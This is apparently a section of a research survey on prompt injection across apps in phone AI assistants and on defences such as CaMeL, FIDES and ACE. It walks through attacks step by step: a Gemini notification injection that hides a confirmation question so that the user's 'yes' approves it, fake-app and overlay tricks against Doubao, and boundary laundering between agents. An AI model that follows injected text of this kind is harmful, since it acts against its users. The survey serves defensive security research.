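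The firmest boundary in Google's documentation is between work and personal apps. According to Android Enterprise's *Android 17 brings intelligent experiences and advanced safeguards for enterprise*, agents in the personal profile cannot access or automate apps in the work profile, which holds an employer's apps and data. Employers can also turn off AI automation entirely on phones they manage. Android can evidently keep an assistant out of a whole group of apps, but this boundary does not separate a shopping app from a banking app when both are in the personal profile.

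European rules may soon let more agents control the screen. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who both work on Android security at Google, object to measures that the European Commission adopted under the Digital Markets Act. They write that Google would have to let users grant screen automation to any app, even one that has not passed a qualification process. Google has a commercial interest in keeping rival agents out, so this is one side's account. But if the measures work as described, a scammer could persuade someone to install a malicious agent and give it control of the screen, without needing to compromise an honest agent.

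### Siri AI

Apple released its new Siri with iOS 27 in September 2026. That month, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published a guide to restricting it, *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026). Siri's control over apps is coming more slowly. Apple opened Siri AI to all developers in early November, but ordinary users had to wait (Antipov, 2026, *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать*). Siri could by then handle some tasks for people testing iOS 27.3, but more control over Apple's own apps is not due until spring 2027, according to *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (AppleInsider, 2026).

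Siri acts in other apps through App Intents, which are actions that an app's developer declares, much like AppFunctions. *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (Niemeyer, 2026), an Apple session for developers, covers actions across apps, content transfer, and the use of on-screen content as context. Here too, one assistant draws on many apps. Sullivan (2026) points out in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that it needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years.

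In one session for developers, Apple warns about prompt injection using the example of an app that checks the user's calendar, chooses guests and teas for a party from friends' profiles, and orders the tea. Apple notes that the feature is exposed to prompt injection because it reads context from several places, and that it can take actions with side effects. Instructions hidden in a friend's profile could therefore influence an order.

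Apple's safeguards include a confirmation before destructive or sensitive actions on shared or public items. According to Apple's *App Intents updates*, developers have to adopt this feature in their apps, so the protection depends on whether they mark the right items. In *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, Crosley summarises what Apple told developers and reports that Siri AI also combines fixed rules with defences that work only some of the time. That leaves open which rules, if any, stop content in one app from causing an action in another.

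9to5Mac describes an attack in which researchers used a Unicode trick to get harmful text past the filters and a second technique to make Apple's underlying model produce the output they wanted. The test covered text tasks such as editing a passage, so it is weak evidence about whether Siri would open an app or send a message for an attacker.

### What the Doubao study found

Zou and colleagues tested Doubao Mobile Assistant as a black box, giving it tasks and watching what it did. They were also proposing Aura as a replacement for such assistants, so they had a reason to emphasise failures that Aura is meant to fix. They write that they chose Doubao for its strong capabilities and deep integration with the phone, not because it was unusually insecure.

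They also listed its system permissions. These are the main ones, in plain words:

| Component | Permissions |
|---|---|
| AI Kernel | Draw over other apps; read shared storage |
| Assistant | Record audio; read protected settings; list all installed apps |
| AutoAction | Read the screen; capture protected video output; inject taps and typing; see, reorder and close running apps |

Zou and colleagues call AutoAction's permissions "God Mode" and argue that compromising the agent would give an attacker complete control of the device. That is plausible if the attacker controls the agent's software, but less plausible if the attacker can only plant text for the agent to read.

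The list may also overstate what the product can do in practice. AutoAction has permission to capture protected video output, but in a test, Doubao's screenshots failed on a page that an app had marked as secure.

#### A fake app and a link in an email

In one test, Doubao opened imitations of WeChat and Gmail on the phone when the user asked for the real apps. Zou and colleagues attribute this to Doubao relying on icons, text, package names and links without checking the cryptographic signature that shows who made an app.

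If a messaging agent's per-app limit identifies WeChat by its name or icon, the agent can use a malicious copy without breaking the limit. The software that enforces the limit has to check the app's signature.

In a test more directly relevant to containment, the user asked Doubao to check a recent email, which contained a link labelled "Open in Sheets". Doubao tapped the link and, when that failed, copied the address and opened it in a browser without warning the user. Content from the email app had led the agent to open a second app, although the user had only asked it to check a message. If the email app is treated as compromised, this fails the first test of containment. An enforced restriction to the email app would have prevented Doubao from opening the browser.

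#### A verification code forwarded on request

Zou and colleagues also asked Doubao to forward a recently received message containing sensitive content such as a verification code. Doubao copied the text and sent it to another contact without filtering it.

They present this as a data leak, but the user had asked for the message to be forwarded and no attacker took part, so it doesn't fail any of the three tests. It does show that nothing in Doubao stopped a code from leaving the phone. If an injected instruction had made the same request, the only remaining protection would have been the model's ability to detect the attack.

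#### An overlay on the agent's private display

Doubao operates apps on a virtual display that the user normally doesn't see. In one of the demonstrations, the agent could still see a pop-up from another app.

The researchers installed an app with permission to draw over other apps and use the accessibility service. It waited until Doubao opened Gmail on the virtual display, then showed a fake slow-network notice with a refresh button there. A person who opened Gmail on the ordinary screen would never have seen the notice. Doubao tapped the button, and the malicious app redirected the tap to a hidden action, which could be confirming a subscription, for example.

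A per-app limit would probably not have helped, because Doubao treated the screen as Gmail, an app it had good reason to use. The test did not cover Google's virtual display, which may handle overlays differently.

#### Blocking banking and messaging apps

Doubao refused to delete an email or transfer money. Zou and colleagues also observed that it worked with fewer and fewer third-party apps, with banking and instant messaging apps among those blocked. They accept that this reduces the danger but criticise the loss of usefulness.

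For the delivery task, such a block would keep the assistant out of the banking app whatever a seller wrote. It would also prevent the assistant from texting Ana if her conversation is in a blocked app. A black-box test cannot easily show whether fixed software or the model enforces the block. If the model does, a planted instruction might get it to make an exception.

### From a notification to Zoom

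*Gemini's Secret Affair*, published by the security company SafeBreach on 3 June 2026, describes the clearest public case of one app's content triggering another function. An attacker could steer Gemini's voice assistant on Android just by sending a message that appeared as a notification from WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or almost any other messaging app.

SafeBreach had earlier attacked Gemini through calendar invitations. In response, Google blocked injected text from immediately calling unrelated tools. It also blocked delayed instructions, such as one to open a window the next time the user says "thanks". When SafeBreach tried a delayed instruction through a notification, Gemini rejected it every time.

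Gemini did open the window if it had first asked "Do you want to open the window?" and the user had said yes. SafeBreach inferred that Google's check compared Gemini's last output with the user's reply. It then looked for a way to put that question in the conversation without the user noticing:

1. The attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions.
2. The user, perhaps while driving, asks Gemini to read new notifications. Utilities loads the message into the conversation.
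3. Following the instructions, Gemini writes the question about the window in Chinese or as the text of a link, which its voice doesn't read aloud. It then asks something harmless, such as "Is that all you needed me to do?"
4. The user says yes to the question they understood.
5. The check matches the "yes" to the question about the window, and Gemini calls the tool.

In the most reliable version of its attack, SafeBreach hid a question in Chinese inside a link. Google's check relied on the record of the conversation, which the attacker could write to. A system dialog with fixed wording, which the assistant could neither write nor answer, would have been much harder to disguise.

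#### What SafeBreach demonstrated

With variants of the attack, SafeBreach got Gemini to open smart windows, save a false name for the user in long-term memory, and schedule a task that read out the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. Gemini's memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a false entry planted through the phone could also affect Gemini on a tablet or smart speaker.

In another demonstration, Gemini opened a web address that redirected to Zoom, and the phone joined a meeting and streamed live video. Google checked addresses against its list of unsafe sites, but SafeBreach argues that almost any site with a harmless history passes. For this demonstration, the researchers set up the test phone so that SafeBreach's own address led to a server they controlled. A real attacker would need their own site that passes the check.

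The simplest attack needed no tools. Gemini announced an invented message as if it came from a real contact, using the first name it found among the user's other notifications, so the attacker did not need to know any contact's name.

#### Which tests of containment failed

Gemini has no separate agent for WhatsApp or Slack, so the three tests apply only by analogy, with the messaging app treated as the compromised part.

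The first test failed because a message from one app caused Gemini to open Zoom. The third also failed because Gemini's smart-home tool, which SafeBreach calls an agent, opened windows against the user's wishes.

The second test's result is less clear. The attacker could obtain live video that the messaging app had no access to, but SafeBreach did not show another app's stored data reaching the attacker. In the impersonation attack, Gemini used a name from another notification but spoke it only to the user. The scheduled task likewise read messages aloud on the user's device.

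An enforced limit on a messaging agent would have stopped the attack from spreading to Zoom only if notifications had reached Gemini through that agent. The Utilities tool collects notifications from many apps and can also open apps and websites. A design with one agent per app would need to split up this tool, or at least ensure that whatever reads strangers' messages cannot open apps or websites.

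#### What Google fixed

SafeBreach reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, which screens text for malicious instructions, had stopped the reported attacks. Google made the change on its servers, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the real world, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

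The fix makes a malicious message less likely to get through, but it doesn't separate reading notifications from opening apps. Google's help page for Utilities still lists both functions. A malicious message with new wording that the classifier misses could follow much the same route, unless other safeguards stop it.

### How much weight such reports can bear

SafeBreach proved that an attack could get from one app's content to another app in a product people were using, with Google's defences switched on. That single demonstration is enough to refute a claim that such an attack is impossible. The laboratory experiments on coordinators cannot prove the same about a real phone.

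Reports on shipped assistants do not show how often the attack would work. SafeBreach gives no success rate for its working attacks, and Zou and colleagues' case studies of Doubao are individual examples. Neither can be compared with the 94% that MobiBound measured, or used to judge whether Gemini is safer than Doubao or Siri. Outsiders have also had little time to test Siri AI's control over apps because it is so new.

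Gizchina's *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (July 2026) described a flaw in Android 16 that let anyone holding a locked phone use Gemini to send texts and restore permissions that the user had taken away from an app. Google had acknowledged the flaw in May and was preparing a fix. The attack requires the phone itself, not a planted message, but it still matters for containment because an assistant that can restore an app's permissions can undo limits the user has set.

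These cases also don't show how well a phone with one agent per app would work. Gemini and Doubao each failed as a single assistant with broad access. That is a reason to try a different design, but Aura or any other replacement would need its own tests on real phones.

News coverage from October to early December 2026 does not appear to report a newer attack of this kind on Gemini or Siri. This is weak evidence that the assistants are safe, because SafeBreach published its findings 290 days after reporting them to Google. Researchers who found a similar flaw this autumn might not publish it until mid-2027.

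## Tests of defences that control what passes between apps

Google fixed SafeBreach's attack with a classifier, which can stop a malicious message only if it recognises it. Other defences are designed for cases where some malicious text gets through, and use conventional software to limit what that text can influence. Some set the plan before any app replies. Others label data and check the labels before each action, or replace private values with placeholders. Of the systems tested, only the one with placeholders runs on Android, and it uses a single agent for all apps. The other results come from simulated assistants and desktop computers, so they apply to per-app phone agents only by inference.

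### A plan that app replies cannot change

After attacking IsolateGPT, Li and colleagues built ACE to withstand the same attacks. ACE handles a request in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that calls imaginary apps, each with a name, a description and types for its inputs and outputs. For the delivery task, these might be an order tracker, an event creator and a message sender.
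2. A second model looks for an installed app that can do the job of each imaginary one. It judges every pair separately, so one app's description cannot exclude a rival. It also writes code to convert the inputs and outputs. If several apps fit, ACE prefers a plan that needs fewer privileges.
3. Conventional software follows the data through the program and rejects it if information could reach an app without clearance for it.
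4. Each app runs in its own container. Apps cannot contact each other directly, so a central process passes values between them and checks the types.

In one example, a program loads the user's bank details and passes them to an email app that has clearance only for personal data. ACE rejects this program before it runs. Its check also covers indirect leaks, such as when a program outputs 0 or 1 depending on a secret.

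Suppose the compromised shop agent again replies that the parcel is on hold until someone confirms a payment. None of ACE's planning models reads the reply, and the program has no step involving the banking app. The container also stops the shop agent from opening another app itself. ACE therefore addresses the first two tests of containment, whether the agent can open another app and whether it can obtain another app's data.

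ACE offers less protection on the third test, which is whether a compromised agent can make another agent act against the user's wishes. The planner's instructions list whole numbers, decimals and text as the available types, so a delivery date would have to be text. This leaves the same gap as in any fixed plan that accepts free text, because the reply could carry a fraudulent link or an instruction for the messaging agent. Li and colleagues' claim that an app's output never reaches a language model is true only of ACE's own models.

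#### ACE's results

Li and colleagues tested ACE on the 1,054 attacks of InjecAgent, the benchmark that also supplied most of the attacks on IsolateGPT. An attack counted as successful if it caused any of the attacker's chosen apps to run. None succeeded, whichever models ACE used. ACE also withstood the three attacks that had worked against IsolateGPT.

The program names every app before the attacker's text arrives, so the perfect score follows almost directly from the design, and the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The user's request in each InjecAgent case involves only one app, so the benchmark reveals little about tasks that pass data between several.

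ACE completed 75.2% of the users' tasks with its best combination of models, GPT-4o for planning and o3-mini for matching, and 47.2% with GPT-4o in both roles. A task counted as complete if ACE chose the right app and ran it without an error. Li and colleagues give no completion rate for the same tasks without ACE, so it is unclear how many failures the design caused.

Some failures occurred because the planner had no information about which apps were installed. For the request "Find my future flight", it proposed a hypothetical app that searches for future flights. The installed app searched existing reservations, and the matching model classified the two apps as different. Li and colleagues suggest that users could add more context to such requests. That might help, but users would have to guess what the planner got wrong.

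The matching step may also be vulnerable to malicious app descriptions, because the model reads each installed app's own description and might be persuaded to accept an app for a job it should not have. Judging each pair separately prevents an app from excluding its rivals, but the app can still overstate what it can do.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, also plans before any app replies, but it checks the data while the plan runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which combines CaMeL with temporal logic to verify plans in advance, describes how the original works. A planning model turns the user's request into a program, and an interpreter runs it and calls the tools. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a separate "quarantined" model without tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the result in a variable with tags that restrict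 its use, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call.

For the delivery task, the quarantined model would read the shop agent's reply and return a date. A hidden instruction in the reply might make the model return the wrong date but could not add a step to the program. A policy could also forbid sending the shop anything derived from the user's bank balance.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that chooses one action at a time. It would handle the delivery task like this:

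1. The planner asks the shop agent about the order.
2. The reply is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
3. An isolated model without tools extracts the date into a second variable.
4. The planner requests a calendar event and a text to Ana, and writes the variable's name where the date should go.
5. Before each action, conventional software inserts the real date and checks the labels against fixed rules.

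One rule allows an action with consequences only if untrusted text did not influence the choice of action. FIDES can apply this rule separately to each part of a tool call, so a message to Ana may include a date from an untrusted source, but the recipient must come from a trusted one.

Another rule protects private data. It applies Denning's rule for combined data to R, the set of people or services permitted to read something:

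R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If the user and the bank may read a balance, and the user and the shop may read an order, then only the user may read a sentence that mentions both. FIDES would block that sentence from reaching the shop.

These rules address the second and third tests of containment. FIDES has one planner with access to every tool, so a seller's text could cause it to open another app unless the rules treat that action as consequential. A per-app limit would add a boundary that applies however the rules classify that action.

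#### What FIDES stopped and what it prevented

Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that they reclassified after inspecting them. The task columns give the share of tasks completed when no attack was present.

| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
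|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped the attacks even with a basic agent, but they also blocked much of its ordinary work. Hiding untrusted replies in variables let the agent do some of that work again in every category except travel, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables correctly. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

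The zeros depend partly on how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. Nobody would have a list of such fields for a real phone, and an attacker could use a field that the designers had wrongly trusted.

AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with rules, all in Slack, but Costa and colleagues did not count these as real successes. Across all the systems, they excluded cases such as attacks that changed text but not the agent's actions, and messages that the rules permitted. On a phone, altered text could still cause the messaging agent to mislead Ana, so some of these cases would fail the third test of containment.

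### Why protecting each agent separately is not enough

CaMeL and FIDES were designed around a single planner. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with a coordinator and several specialised sub-agents, which is much closer to having one agent per app. Every agent ran its own copy of CaMeL.

In one experiment, the user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its instruction for the notification agent, whose planner treated that instruction as a trusted request from its user. The planner then added a step that emailed the details to the attacker.

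Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. They also prove that in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can include tool results in the instructions they send.

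Their solution, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data whenever one agent calls another. For the delivery task, the calls could look like this:

```
d = shop_agent("Find the delivery date of the latest order.", {})
messaging_agent("Text Ana the value called date.", {"date": d})
```

Each call starts with an instruction, followed by data in braces. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on anything a tool has returned. The messaging agent's planner therefore receives only the fixed sentence and writes a program that sends the value to Ana without reading it. This should hold even if an attacker controls the shop agent's entire output, because the coordinator treats the whole reply as data.

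#### Results with several agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised sub-agents, such as one each for email, calendar and files. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
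| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks, and every attack that still succeeded involved boundary laundering. The low success rates probably understate the danger, because the benchmark's attacks were not written to exploit this weakness. An attacker who knew about it would try to write text that survives the coordinator's summary.

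Running CaMeL in each agent also stopped the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials, because the database agent could not add a step after reading the planted text.

The researchers ran all these tests without policies on where data may go. The zeros for multi-CaMeL therefore show that attackers could not add steps, but not that private data stayed where it belonged. If the user's own request involves both the bank and the shop, a phone would also need a policy on where data may go.

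### Placeholders for private data

*AOHP*, the open-source fork of Android, protects private values by hiding them from the agent. It does not need a separate agent for each app. The process has four steps:

1. Before a screen, file, notification or tool reply reaches the agent, the system replaces private values with placeholders that name only the type of data, such as a payment card or a home address. It stores the real values in a vault. App developers can mark private fields, and detection rules cover unmarked ones.
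2. The agent plans its actions using the placeholders.
3. To use a private value, the agent sends a request to a trusted part of the system. This component checks where the value came from, where it would go and for what purpose, and asks the user for approval if necessary.
4. If the request passes, the trusted component enters the real value into the form or function call. When it computes something from a private value and the result is also private, the agent receives another placeholder.

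Suppose the shop demands the user's bank balance before it reveals the delivery date. The agent could open the banking app, but it would see a placeholder instead of the balance. If it tried to enter the balance in the shop's form, the system would check the destination and either ask the user or refuse. This addresses the second test of containment. It also covers the retyping that often succeeded in MobiBound, as long as the system recognises the balance as private.

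AOHP does not keep the agent out of the banking app, so it does not address the first test. It partly addresses the third test by requiring consent for transfers and payments. But a false delivery date is not private, so it could reach the calendar and Ana without any warning.

#### More completed tasks, but little evidence on attacks

AOHP's developers compared it with ordinary Android on 30 tasks they wrote themselves, using the agent OpenClaw on both systems. The average completion rate, which includes partial credit, rose from 54.44% on Android to 75.56% on AOHP. OpenClaw fully completed 13 tasks on Android and 20 on AOHP. On the 11 tasks it completed on both systems, it used 51.55% fewer tokens and took 44.21% less time on AOHP.

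The developers attribute these gains to better ways of reading screens, handling files and catching notifications. The higher completion rate shows that a system with a vault can be useful. The developers didn't test these improvements without the vault, so nobody knows whether the privacy protection itself made tasks harder.

The evidence on security comes from one payment app that the developers built and annotated for the purpose. AOHP passed all five checks:

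- It hid account and card details from the agent.
- It let ordinary actions proceed without extra approval.
- It required consent for transfers, payments and sharing sensitive files.
- It refused requests that its policy did not cover.
- It removed private details from notifications about transactions.

These tests checked that the functions work, with no attacker trying to get around them. They also provide little evidence about apps whose developers have not marked any private fields. If the detection rules miss a balance drawn in an unusual font or inside an image, the agent may see the real number.

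### Tasks that depend on what an app returns

A coordinator cannot plan a request such as "do what Ana's message asks" in advance, because the right actions depend on data that the agent has yet to read. Costa and colleagues found this dependence in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, or about 20 of the 97 tasks altogether. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocked many of these tasks by design, because the file was untrusted.

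*Learning to Inject* (2026) criticises defences such as CaMeL for giving up the flexibility that makes agents useful. Costa and colleagues partly address this by letting the planner ask the isolated model a yes/no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, or have it choose from a fixed list of actions. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a rule can permit an action that depends on one untrusted bit. They left this feature out of their tests, so the completion rates do not show how much it would help.

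A plan fixed in advance can also have several branches. A coordinator could write one set of steps for a parcel that arrives this week and another for a late one, but this works only if the coordinator anticipates the right cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on ordinary tasks occurred because an agent had committed to a plan before seeing data that called for a different action.

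They measured this cost on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a coordinator and four sub-agents manage industrial equipment:

| Change | Average loss, all five models | Average loss, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding CaMeL to each agent | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Moving from that to multi-CaMeL | 3.2 points | 0.85 points |

Separating instructions from data between agents therefore causes little further loss when each agent already plans in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the remaining loss to shrink as models improve. The two strongest models did lose less, which supports this, but even a better planner has to plan without the contents of Ana's message.

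### Apps that offer only a screen

CaMeL, FIDES and ACE all work with structured functions. A tap gives their rules only a point on the screen to check.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate desktop apps through the screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to write branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. While the plan runs, a vision model describes the screen, a separate check tests whether a predicted condition is true, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

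Such plans are much longer than those for structured functions. They averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the protected version completed 31 (28%) at the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. Achieving the second figure in practice would require a way to pick out the successful attempt and discard the others. This may be possible for a change to a document, but not for a text message, which can't be discarded once it is sent.

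The protection made the agent use 1.88 times as many tokens. A version based on FIDES reached similar completion rates but used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again with the full history at every step. This overhead could be large on a phone, where even a short task may take dozens of taps.

Foerster and colleagues also found that an attacker can misdirect an agent that follows a fixed plan by making it misread the screen. They placed an imitation cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already contained a step to close such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped this for simple banners but not for more complex ones. A second model that checked the result did not reliably catch the attack either, and missed one that altered the advertisement's pixels.

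The attacker could not add a step to the planner's plan, but a plan with many fallback branches gives an attacker many steps to choose from. On a phone, an enforced per-app limit would keep a misdirected tap from operating a second app, though the shop app could still trick its own agent into placing an order.

Foerster and colleagues are more hopeful. They found that many desktop tasks depend less on live observation than they seem to, and that developers can write common routines once and reuse them in every plan. The planner's ability mattered much more than the vision model's. However, their system had no rules about where data may go, because nobody has yet found a reliable way to apply such rules to clicks.

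### Labels that spread and approvals that nobody reads

In the FIDES test, the basic agent's whole conversation was labelled untrusted once it had read one untrusted message, and as a result it completed only 20% of the Slack tasks. Variables prevent this loss of trust as long as the planner does not open them or make unnecessary requests. In one Slack task, the planner lowered the conversation's trust level by requesting a list of channels, although the user had already named the right one.

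ACE's labels can also spread to harmless data. ACE gives everything an app returns the app's full label, because the output might contain any data the app has clearance for. If the user gave the messaging app clearance for shopping, calendar and financial data, even a harmless reply from Ana would count as all three, and ACE could not pass it to the shop.

Someone also has to assign the labels. ACE relies on the user to label every source of information, including requests, and misses leaks from mislabelled sources. Most phone users would not do this for dozens of apps. FIDES can infer some labels, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but the email may have been shared with other people.

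When a rule blocks something useful, the easiest solution is to ask the user. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to "confirmation fatigue" and give attackers a chance to deceive users. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of IsolateGPT, especially for tasks with many steps. They instead check the whole plan once, which reduces interruptions but requires more labelling.

AOHP relies more on user approval. Its requests can show where the data comes from, where it would go and what would happen next, which is more informative than an ordinary permission dialog. Its developers acknowledge that they still need to make approvals understandable without interrupting the user too often. None of these studies measured how people respond to the requests. A user who has approved sharing a card number for several genuine purchases may well approve sharing it for a false refund,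 even if the dialog names the shop correctly.

For the delivery task, a good design would need few or no approvals, because the user has already named the calendar and Ana. As with payment details in shared memory, approval is best kept for rare, high-risk actions, such as sending bank data to a shop.

### False answers and indirect leaks

The shop agent can report the wrong delivery date even if every rule works. ACE would accept the date as text, FIDES would permit it as an untrusted value in a message, multi-CaMeL would pass it on as data, and AOHP would not treat it as private.

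Something similar happened without any attacker in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. When a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or period, it sometimes returned data for a different one. Because the coordinator had written its program in advance, it could continue without detecting the error. A shop agent, for example, might return the date of another order. The system could require the order number along with the date and compare that number with the user's request. This would catch an accidental error, but a compromised agent could return the right number with the wrong date.

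A system can also follow every rule and still make a poor decision. In one banking task, the user wanted the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The planner classified a payment as suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password. The rules allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the choice.

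Indirect flows of the kind Denning described also remain possible. If the phone texts Ana only when there is enough money for lunch, she learns something about the balance from whether the text arrives. FIDES deliberately permits these flows, because blocking them would rule out most outgoing actions after the agent has read anything private. ACE's check covers indirect flows within a plan. CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect flows, and multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so an untrusted value may keep a trusted label and end up in an instruction to another agent.

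Small leaks may also add up when several agents work in sequence. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, consider a chain of N agents, each with its own secret. If the output of agent i reveals at most εᵢ bits about that agent's secret, they show that the final output reveals at most

2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + ε_N

bits about all the secrets together. For three agents with a limit of one bit each, the bound is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 bits. This is a ceiling, and the real leak may be much smaller. It also applies to agents in a chain, whereas most phone designs send every reply through a coordinator. But it means that a privacy limit on each app agent does not by itself guarantee an equally strict limit for the whole phone.

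Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers a coordinator that calls sub-agents and receives their replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave systems where agents share memory or message each other directly to future work. They also warn that if an agent keeps its conversation history, replies from an earlier task must not enter the context of a later one.
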